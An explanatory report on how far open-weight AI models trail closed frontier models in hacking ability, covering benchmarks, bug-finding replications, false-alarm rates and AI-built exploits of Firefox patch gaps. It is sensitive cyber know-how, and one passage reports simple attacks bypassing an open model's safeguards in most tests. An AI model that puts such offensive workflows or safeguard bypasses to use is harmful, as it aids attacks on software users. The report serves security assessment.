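In 2026, most estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. To measure the lag, a tester finds a closed model that performs about as well as the open-weight one and counts the months between their release dates. The estimate depends on the tasks, the budget for each attempt and the closed models the tester includes.

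### Measurements of hacking ability

AISI's first comparison, published in July 2026, used 70 of its 96 short tasks so that it could include older models. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. With five attempts per task of up to 2.5 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

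The lag was longer on The Last Ones, the 32-step range, where each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and matched Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. Opus 4.5 got about as far, so GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking, so the "4 to 7 months" in AISI's summary understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks.

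The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 in hacking. In general ability, it matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. But four months had been long enough for the frontier to move a long way, as the scores in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) show:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
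| ExploitBench (building exploits, with credit for partial progress) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF Archive Diamond (capture-the-flag challenges) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 finished the range in one of its ten runs, while the strongest closed models finished in six or seven of ten.

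K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most severe outcome on this test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

More attempts would help K3 on the range. If it finishes 10% of its runs, nine runs give it about the same chance of finishing at least once as one run of a model that finishes 60%. But the 10% comes from one success in ten runs, so K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, and the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 2 to about 360. For code execution, K3 has no successes from which to estimate a rate.

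Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to its GLM-5.2, on August 14. The company had trained it specifically to find flaws, by letting it practise on hacking tasks (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Z.ai reported no lag behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, where GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 trailed on ExploitBench, with 54.4% against 78.0% for Mythos 5.

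Epoch AI combines many hacking tests into one index. In October, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the frontier was 171, reached by both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the lag at six to seven months and warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

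### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's and AISI's estimates of the lag differ partly because Epoch AI measures it up to October, while AISI measures it up to the open-weight model's release. On the same index, GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind when Z.ai announced it in August.

The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using an index of general ability from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4, when Moonshot published its weights, and 93 days behind on December 3. Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1.

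Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that anyone can use. The lag behind restricted models such as Mythos Preview may be longer, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they never released.

A model can also lag further in hacking than in general ability. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure but far behind the best US models at building exploits. Distillation may be one reason. The Decoder notes that the results fit an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's technology. If that is true, K3 may have learned less about hacking because closed models block many hacking requests, leaving fewer answers to copy.

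Public tests may overstate an open-weight model's ability if its training data included the answers. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. But on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Scores also vary with the testing setup. The same model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one.

All these hacking comparisons measure what a model can do when nothing blocks it. AISI and CAISI tested the closed US models with system-level safeguards switched off, but the public gets them with safeguards on. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. The best open-weight model may already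 be the best model available to an attacker who can't get around a closed model's safeguards.

The lag doesn't shrink steadily either. Epoch AI finds that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months it estimated earlier. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap moves in cycles, with a leading developer jumping ahead using a new method and others then working out the method and copying it. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models took to catch up with an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next.

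### An open-weight model with less hacking data

Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the weights by removing security-related material from two stages of training, while keeping general coding tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company compared the published version with one trained on all the data, using an internal test. The model gets source code, a short hint and a working copy of software with a recently disclosed flaw, and has to achieve arbitrary code execution. Within three attempts, the version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the published version solved 81.0%.

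A few more attempts might make up that difference. If all the tasks were equally hard, the published model would reach 90.5% with five attempts instead of three. But if it completely lacks some skills without the missing data, it might never reach that score.

Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Kimi K3 never achieved code execution on ExploitBench, but Moonshot's internal test can't be compared directly with that benchmark because the two differ in software, hints and number of attempts.

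### How the forecasts turned out

In April and May 2026, several people predicted how soon other models would match Mythos Preview. When this happened depends on what counts as a match. On September 29, less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that comparable models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. But they claim only that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building complete exploits, not that the two models are equally good. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3. On Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3 was still five points behind Mythos Preview in late October.

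Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on May 5 that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months behind" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*). PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* adds that he expected them to catch up in that time, which would be between November 2026 and May 2027. If GLM-5.3 counts as catching up, it came at least a month earlier than he predicted. By the stricter standard of Epoch AI's index, his forecast was still unresolved in October.

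In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor said defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up. This was the most accurate forecast if GLM-5.3 counts as catching up, and slightly too early if it doesn't. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) that Chinese open models would have these capabilities within a year and a half. If GLM-5.3 counts, his prediction came true about a year before his deadline.

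Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, made a different prediction, which Axios (2026) reported in April. He expected *other AI companies* to release similar models in 6 to 18 months. That estimate was too slow, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and in AISI's tests it carried out a complete attack almost as well as Mythos Preview. Even if GPT-5.5 doesn't count as similar, GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of Mythos Preview by October, at the start of Graham's range.

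Adding the lag AISI measured, four to seven months, to the date of the April announcement would have given a range of August to November, which in hindsight was a better guide than most of the forecasts. AISI warned, however, that its measurements did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Converting attempts into months

Nobody has measured how many attempts make up for a month of lag, but earlier estimates allow a rough illustration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to reach a given ability by a factor of about six each year. A model that is m months behind therefore resembles a current model trained with 6^(m/12) times less compute. This factor is 1.8 for a lag of four months and 2.8 for seven months.

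The published exchange rates for Hex and science questions are about 1.2 to 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training. Calling this number r gives:

extra inference = 6^(r × m / 12)

With r = 1.2 and a four-month lag, the open-weight model needs twice as many tokens as the closed one. With r = 1.4 and a seven-month lag, it needs 4.3 times as many. With r = 2, the rate Villalobos and Atkinson estimated for repeated sampling on tasks that are easy to check, it needs 3 to 8 times as many. By this calculation, a handful of attempts would remove the whole lag.

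The same formula shows how many months a given number of attempts would be worth:

| Attempts | r = 1.2 | r = 1.4 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 13 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 100 | 26 months | 22 months | 15 months |
| 1,000 | 39 months | 33 months | 23 months |

The bottom row is hard to believe because it implies that a thousand runs of a model from January 2025 or earlier could match the best models of December 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model still scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios.

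The formula also assumes steady progress, but Mythos Preview was a jump. Epoch AI estimates that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend in February, the improvement from it to Mythos Preview in April equaled about nine months of ordinary progress. GLM-5.2, which performs like Opus 4.6, would then need five to seven times as many tokens as Mythos Preview to match it.

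Extra attempts could plausibly close the gap on capture-the-flag challenges. If the challenges in CAISI's test were all equally hard, GLM-5.2 could match Mythos Preview's score with three attempts at each. It would need somewhat more attempts if their difficulty varied.

Repeated sampling doesn't close the gap for exploits. Kimi K3 is better than GLM-5.2 at building them, but it achieved code execution on none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. At 95% confidence, its average success rate is at most about 7%. Even at 7%, seven attempts per task would bring K3 to at most 40%, below the leading models' 49%. If its true rate is 0.1%, K3 would need more than 600 attempts per task to match them.

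### Why models stall with large budgets

GLM-5.2's runs on The Last Ones don't fit the conversion, which treats an older model as a slower version of a newer one. Up to step 11, GLM-5.2 needed about as many tokens as Opus 4.6, so there was no lag for extra tokens to remove. After that, it made little progress with the rest of its 100 million tokens, and it would probably have stalled at the same place with four times the budget.

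Exchange rates can't predict such a stall because they only cover scores that both models reach. A stall can come from one missing skill, which a developer may be able to supply by changing what it trains the model on. ExploitBench scores rose from 21% or 24% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3 within two months. Some of that rise may reflect differences between CAISI's testing setup and Z.ai's, but training on hacking tasks probably explains much of the rest. An average rate of algorithmic progress would not have predicted such a fast rise.

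Kimi K3's main problem seems to be reliability. Irregular found that it had enough security knowledge but was worse than the best closed models at keeping a long operation coherent and turning partial progress into a finished attack. It was still the first open-weight model to solve any scenario in CyScenarioBench, a few months after the first closed models did. When tested on finding new flaws in real software, it made progress but produced no confirmed result.

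Fresh attempts help with this kind of unreliability, and K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs. GLM-5.2 failed to finish in all ten of its runs, but Moonshot released K3 just a month later. For anyone stuck at step 11 in June, waiting for K3 would have been more dependable than buying more runs of GLM-5.2.

### When both models get more attempts

AISI repeated its short-task comparison with a larger budget, using all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. By the formula above, this twentyfold increase in tokens per attempt would have been equivalent to 10 to 17 months of progress if only the open-weight models had received it. The closed models received it too, so the lag stayed the same.

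At the illustrative rate of two to four times the tokens, a weaker model needs 200 to 400 attempts to match a frontier model's hundred. This is its best case. The multiple may grow with the budget, since newer models gain more from extra tokens on capture-the-flag tasks.

Users of restricted models make many attempts. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Repeating that search with an open-weight model would take several times as many tokens, even if the exchange rate held throughout. An attacker has much less to do, because one serious unpatched flaw may be enough.

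## Did small open models find the same bugs as Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic itself used many runs to find the flaws it announced with Mythos Preview. In these runs, the model rated a program's files, searched them separately and filtered the reports. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000 in total, turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and found a 16-year-old flaw and several others.

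A fair test would therefore compare a thousand runs of Mythos Preview with a thousand or more runs of an open-weight model, without indicating to either model where the flaws are. None of the replications below does this. Most of them give cheaper models code in which Anthropic had already found a flaw and check whether the models detect it. They focus on the subtle OpenBSD flaw and on a simpler, 17-year-old flaw that lets an attacker take over a machine through the network in FreeBSD, another operating system.

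### The same flaws under different conditions

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, published the first replication on the day of Anthropic's announcement. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, isolated the function (a short section of a program that does one job) containing the FreeBSD flaw. He gave it to eight inexpensive models, most of them open-weight, with some background on where the function's data came from. Each model answered in a single call, without tools. All eight detected the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt also hinted at what to consider, but only gpt-oss-120b's answer explained the whole flaw. Kimi K2's answer explained part of it, and Qwen3-32B classified the code as safe.

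Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave models less help. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports giving each model a simple instruction to find the vulnerability, eight times with the whole file and eight times with only the flawed function. The models were three leading closed ones and two that Semgrep calls open-source, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. With the whole file, no model completely and correctly explained either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw. With only the function, the three closed models recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time and Qwen did so in seven of eight tests. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 and Qwen each gave a complete explanation once.

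*We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, by Vidoc Security, another company that sells AI security tools, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent. The model first divided a file into parts. A separate run then examined each part and could consult the rest of the program. Vidoc made three attempts per flaw. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in the cryptography library Botan every time. Opus also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither fully identified the flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL, another cryptography library.

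Vidoc used two closed models, so its results aren't direct evidence about open-weight models. They are indirectly relevant because AISI later found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 might also match Opus in Vidoc's workflow, but Vidoc didn't test it.

The results for the FreeBSD flaw show how much depends on what the model receives:

| Model | Test | Code provided | Runs that found the flaw |
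|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) | Fort | Function, with background | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Semgrep | Function only | 0 to 4 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Semgrep | Whole file | 0 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | Semgrep | Function only | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Semgrep | Whole file | 0 of 8 as its main finding, 7 of 8 as a later one |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Vidoc Security | Whole file, examined in parts | 3 of 3 |

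The second row is a range because Semgrep gives conflicting counts. R1's zero in the third row is weak evidence that it can't find the flaw in the whole file. Eight failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 31%, and at that rate ten scans would almost certainly find the flaw.

Models have much less to search when someone isolates the function for them. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files, and in Fort's first test the models didn't have to choose the file or the function. He acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, but argues that a well-designed system would narrow down the code in the same way. Vidoc's results partly support him, because the model divided up the file itself, though Vidoc still chose the file. Vidoc spent up to $30 per file, so scanning the whole FreeBSD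 kernel this way could cost about $1 million. Using this method on a whole operating system would require a cheap way to choose files first, such as Anthropic's ratings.

### The cost of false alarms

Soon after Fort published his results, the critic Chase Brower gave gpt-oss-20b the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the flawed function in all 18 trials, but they also flagged the corrected one in 12 of 18. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-20b flagged the corrected function every time.

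Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one real flaw. If a model wrongly flags safe functions at that rate, a scan produces about 6,700 false alarms. An expert who spent ten minutes on each would need about 28 working weeks to review them.

The false-alarm rate could be much lower on ordinary code, because many functions contain nothing suspicious, whereas a corrected function looks almost exactly like the flawed one. Fort's prompt also probably raised the rate by encouraging the models to find something. But even a 1% rate would produce 100 false alarms for the one real flaw. Three correct answers from gpt-oss-120b are too few to show that its rate is low enough, because a model that wrongly flags half of all safe functions would get three in a row right one time in eight.

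Leading closed models also raise many false alarms when they work without a filter. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports false-alarm rates from 15% to 46% on single functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the flaws but flagged 43% of the safe functions. The paper promotes its authors' own security model, so they have an interest in showing that general models do badly. Even the lowest rate, 15%, would mean 1,500 false alarms in the example.

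More runs can produce more false alarms. If a model wrongly flags each safe function in 5% of runs, and its mistakes are random, ten runs will flag about 40% of the safe functions at least once. Filtering out these false alarms by keeping only the functions that most runs flag would also discard flaws the model rarely notices, which repeated sampling is supposed to find.

Hacktron, which sells automated security reviews, tested how often closed models found two known flaws in a login system. GPT-5.4-nano found one of the flaws in 1 of 10 scans at about $2.80 each, while Opus 4.6 found it in all 7 of its scans at about $79 each. If nano's true rate is 10%, 20 scans would cost $56 and have an 88% chance of finding the flaw. But nano reported about 78 possible flaws per scan, so 20 scans would produce around 1,560 reports to check, compared with about 260 from one Opus scan. Many of nano's reports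 would be duplicates, but the time spent checking them could easily make its 20 scans more expensive overall than one Opus scan.

### Filtering the reports

Fort replied to his critics that the software around the model should catch the false alarms. A week after the first test, his *System Over Model* presented a simple scanner that does this. One model call describes a file, and a second looks for flaws. Further calls try to refute each finding, and a last one decides whether to keep it.

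He gave the scanner the whole FreeBSD file, which has 1,653 lines, and ran it three times with each of six models, three of them open-weight. It found the flaw in 13 of 18 scans and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 scans of the corrected file. For the three open-weight models, which he had also used in his first test, false alarms fell from 4 of 9 trials to 1 of 9, but detections also fell, from 9 of 9 to 6 of 9. Repeated sampling can recover the missed detections. If each scan has a two-in-three chance of finding the flaw, three scans will find it at least once 96% of the time.

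However, the low false-alarm rate covers only reports of that flaw. It excludes any other false reports from the scanner in the same file, which a user would also have to check.

Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, a closed model. Filtering left hundreds of findings. With help from coding assistants, he reviewed the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, and some were real flaws. One was a memory error about 26 years old, whose severity FreeBSD's security team was still assessing. When he gave three open-weight models the file containing that error, they found it in 9 of 10 scans. All of this work, including a scan of OpenBSD's kernel, cost under $100. The FreeBSD scan shows that a cheap model can find new flaws in a huge program without being told where to look, although the model that scanned the whole kernel wasn't open-weight.

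AISLE also received credit for three FreeBSD security advisories, the same number as Anthropic in that release cycle. This is weak evidence of what open-weight models can do, because AISLE's commercial system has used a range of models, including Anthropic's.

The most useful outside check is *System Over Model, Tested* by clearbluejar, a security researcher who sells courses on these methods. It used Fort's scanner with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B, on about 50 files, one of which contained the FreeBSD flaw. Both models missed the flaw at first. In further scans of the affected file, Gemma found it 17 times out of 17, and the gpt-oss-20b finding got through the filter 11 times out of 14. The whole project cost about $12, so running the models again was a very cheap way to find a flaw they had missed.

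But the filter accepted 30 findings from Gemma's first scan, and only one was a real defect, unrelated to the flaw Anthropic had found. In an extra step, the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw, which reduced the 30 to 5. When clearbluejar added the FreeBSD flaw to the list, this step kept it in all five trials.

At the same rates, scanning all 35,000 kernel files would leave about 21,000 findings, or 3,500 with the extra step. These estimates are probably too high, because network code probably contains more suspicious-looking passages than the rest of the kernel, and Fort's own scan left only hundreds of findings. But a filter that works well on 50 files can still leave an expert with months of work on a whole operating system.

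### Which flaws do repeated scans miss?

In July, AISLE published a larger test, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026). It used 95 flaws that the company's system had found in eight software projects. Ten inexpensive models, five of them open-weight, each scanned the affected files four times. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, found 62 of the flaws, and the best closed one found 65. The test included no frontier models, so it doesn't show how far behind Mythos Preview either model would be.

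Each model found 12 to 20 more flaws in four scans than in one. On average, one scan found roughly 36% of the flaws and four found 53%. If all the flaws had been equally hard to find, four scans would have found about 83%, so each model kept missing many of the same ones. One scan by each of the four best models found 68 flaws on average, slightly more than the 65 found in four scans by the best model.

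Eleven flaws were missed by all ten models, even when a model first wrote a security briefing on the code. Nine of the eleven were in C programs. The FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels are also written mostly in C, and the median model found only 31% of the flaws in C programs. Simecek and colleagues suggest that the evidence for these flaws is often spread across code outside the files the model is examining.

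Users had to review three or four findings for each flaw the models rediscovered, which is manageable. But every file set in the test contained a known flaw. A real search also covers thousands of files without one, and the test doesn't measure how many false alarms those files would add.

The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, argues that repeated sampling stops helping to find bugs once a model has tried all the lines of reasoning it is likely to try. After that, he says, the model's intelligence determines what it can find. He gives the OpenBSD flaw as an example. The results on C programs fit this argument, but four scans per model are too few to show where the limit is. The replications don't settle the OpenBSD case either, because although no open-weight model fully explained the flaw from the whole file without a hint, Semgrep made only eight attempts with each model.

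Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini reach a similar conclusion in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, which reports a test at Hacktron on 15 flaws in a web application. GPT-5.5 found eleven, DeepSeek V4 eight and GLM-5.2 seven. Every open-weight model missed one critical flaw that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found. Pedhapati and his co-authors say that a given model can't find some flaws whatever software surrounds it, but they ran too few scans to prove that.

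*Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* provides the strongest evidence that an open-weight model can find a serious new flaw. Niels Provos, the programmer who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, built software that directs a model through a long investigation and has it confirm each suspected flaw by running a test. With it, the open-weight GLM 5.1 found a previously unknown 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library. Five runs averaged 27 million tokens each, and the cost per run was similar to the $30 he paid with Claude Sonnet 4.6. He has not named the library because its developers are still dealing with the flaw. But GLM 5.1 is not a small model, and a smaller one he tried could not follow the procedure.

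Tests of this kind remove most false alarms. Carlini and colleagues used a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs, and they encountered no false alarms on FFmpeg. The tool is free and works with any model. But it detects only memory errors, and only if the model produces an input that triggers them.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June 2026 and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. It found a clear jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding them on a fixed budget.

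At 21 organisations, including users of Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could reflect a better model, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them.

Results from curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, suggest the same. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier tools had found nearly everything Mythos Preview could have found in curl. But curl may have had few flaws left for any model to find, which would make it a poor test of the difference between models.

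Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws mostly because it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This is partly because it is good at building exploits, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. If an open-weight model finds the same flaw but can't exploit it, the user has to confirm the flaw some other way.

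## Can open-weight models turn flaws into working attacks?

A bug report only has to show that a program can go wrong, often with a web page that crashes a browser. A crash is of little use to attackers, who want to read files or run programs on the victim's computer. To do that, they have to turn the flaw into control over part of the browser's memory, and then over what the browser does. Browsers also run web pages inside a sandbox, a barrier between the page and the rest of the computer, and getting past it often takes a second flaw. A model has to complete every step to produce a working attack.

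A working exploit is easier to check than a bug report. If an exploit is supposed to read a secret file, a tester can put a random string in the file and see whether the exploit returns it. Crashes usually need an expert's attention. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that manual checking of 759 crashes in the paper behind the CyberGym benchmark confirmed nine new flaws. Checking all 759 at ten minutes each would take about three working weeks.

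An exploit can still succeed by luck, for example because it depends on where the browser happened to store something in memory. Running it several more times usually reveals this, so false positives hardly limit repeated sampling on exploits.

### How ExploitBench works

ExploitBench, the benchmark on which GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did badly, uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs the code in web pages. According to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, the model receives a version of V8 that still has the flaw, along with the patch that later fixed it, and has up to 300 turns to exploit it. The model therefore doesn't have to find the flaw itself.

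A program checks for 16 abilities, grouped into five levels. At the lower levels, it runs the model's code on both the flawed and the repaired version and compares the results. At the higher levels, the exploit has to answer a new challenge in each of several runs, with V8's memory arranged differently each time. The top level is arbitrary code execution, which in a browser amounts to taking over a tab.

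Cheng and colleagues published results in May 2026 from running each model six times on each flaw. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards control inside V8's own sandbox. Only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox. It achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so on any flaw with the standard scaffold, though one did on two flaws with a proprietary scaffold.

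The 54.4% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench seems to include credit for partial progress. Counting only complete exploits gives a much lower result for the same model, and is a better guide to whether an attacker would end up with a working exploit.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, two weeks after it announced the model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and its licence lets anyone use and modify the model. Its safeguards would do little to stop a determined attacker.

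Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Antipov (2026) reports in *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия* that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Opus 4.6 were all close to zero.

The success rates are 12.2% for GLM-5.3 and 13.7% for Mythos Preview. If every flaw were equally hard, nine attempts by GLM-5.3 would be about as likely to produce a working attack as eight by Mythos Preview. The difference could be due to chance. If the attempts are treated as independent, the results are consistent with GLM-5.3's success rate being anywhere from six percentage points lower to three points higher.

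The two models have equal averages but may not be able to exploit the same flaws. The 410 attempts work out to ten for each of the 41 flaws, so GLM-5.3's 50 successes could come from five flaws that it exploits every time, or they could be spread over all 41. A thousand more attempts would add no new flaws in the first case, but in the second they would bring the share of flaws exploited at least once close to 100%. Mythos Preview's successes seem to be spread fairly widely, since it exploited 21 flaws in six runs each in the May test. The number of flaws GLM-5.3 exploited at least once would be more informative than its total of 50 successes.

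The averages also don't show that GLM-5.3 has reached the frontier. Mythos Preview was five months old by then, and OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. KrASIA reports that Z.ai acknowledged GLM-5.3 was better at reviewing code and at finding and confirming flaws than at exploiting them in depth or carrying out complete operations.

Anthropic also used a private test built from OSS-Fuzz, a collection of widely used open-source programs. Antipov reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of what the program did next in 4% of runs, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved none of the 100 tasks. If the tasks were all equally hard, GLM-5.3 would need three attempts for every two by Mythos Preview to get the same results. This gap is wider than the one on ExploitBench, but a few extra attempts could still close it.

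Both tests begin with a known flaw. In another experiment, a researcher gave GLM-5.3 a copy of a popular browser for Linux and let it look for flaws itself. Within a day, the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read any file on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's developer but did not name the browser publicly. This result is more worrying than the benchmark scores, but it is a single demonstration and gives no success rate.

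### Six Firefox releases

Epoch AI tested a case between a known flaw and an unknown one. Mozilla publishes security fixes in the source code of its Firefox browser before users receive the update with them. During this time, known as the patch gap, an attacker can read a fix, work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. Mozilla makes this harder by describing the fixes as ordinary improvements.

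Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of the six Firefox releases that were current between September 17 and October 26. The model received the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of the release, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. It then had to recognise which changes concerned security, choose a flaw and build the attack without further help.

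GLM-5.3 compromised all six releases. In each case, it built a web page that sent a file from the visitor's computer to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computation.

Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox research, or at least $17,000 for each of the six releases. This includes preliminary tests and work on a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of this preparation, but probably less than the researchers, who also had to measure the results. Once the environment exists, the next attack again costs about $1,000.

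The six successes are also less independent than they look, because all the attacks on the most recent releases used the same unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's protections, together with a flaw from the patch gap. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw in Firefox 159 on October 27. A new attack would probably need another flaw to replace it, and the experiment doesn't show how often GLM-5.3 could find one.

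Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports a related test in which Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. This doesn't make it worse than GLM-5.3, because GLM-5.3 could choose among all the fixes that Mozilla had published and only had to read a file, while Mythos Preview had to run its own code. An attacker also needs only one usable flaw per release. If a model had an 8 in 18 chance of exploiting each patch and a release left five of them open, it would have a 95% chance of exploiting at least one.

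Little of the Firefox result seems to come from repeated sampling in the strict sense. During a long run, GLM-5.3 diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that didn't work and added stages to the attack when Firefox's protections stopped the first one. Fresh attempts would have lost that progress. The model could work this way because it had its own copy of Firefox, where a failed attack had no penalty and alerted nobody.

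### Why Chrome gave opposite results

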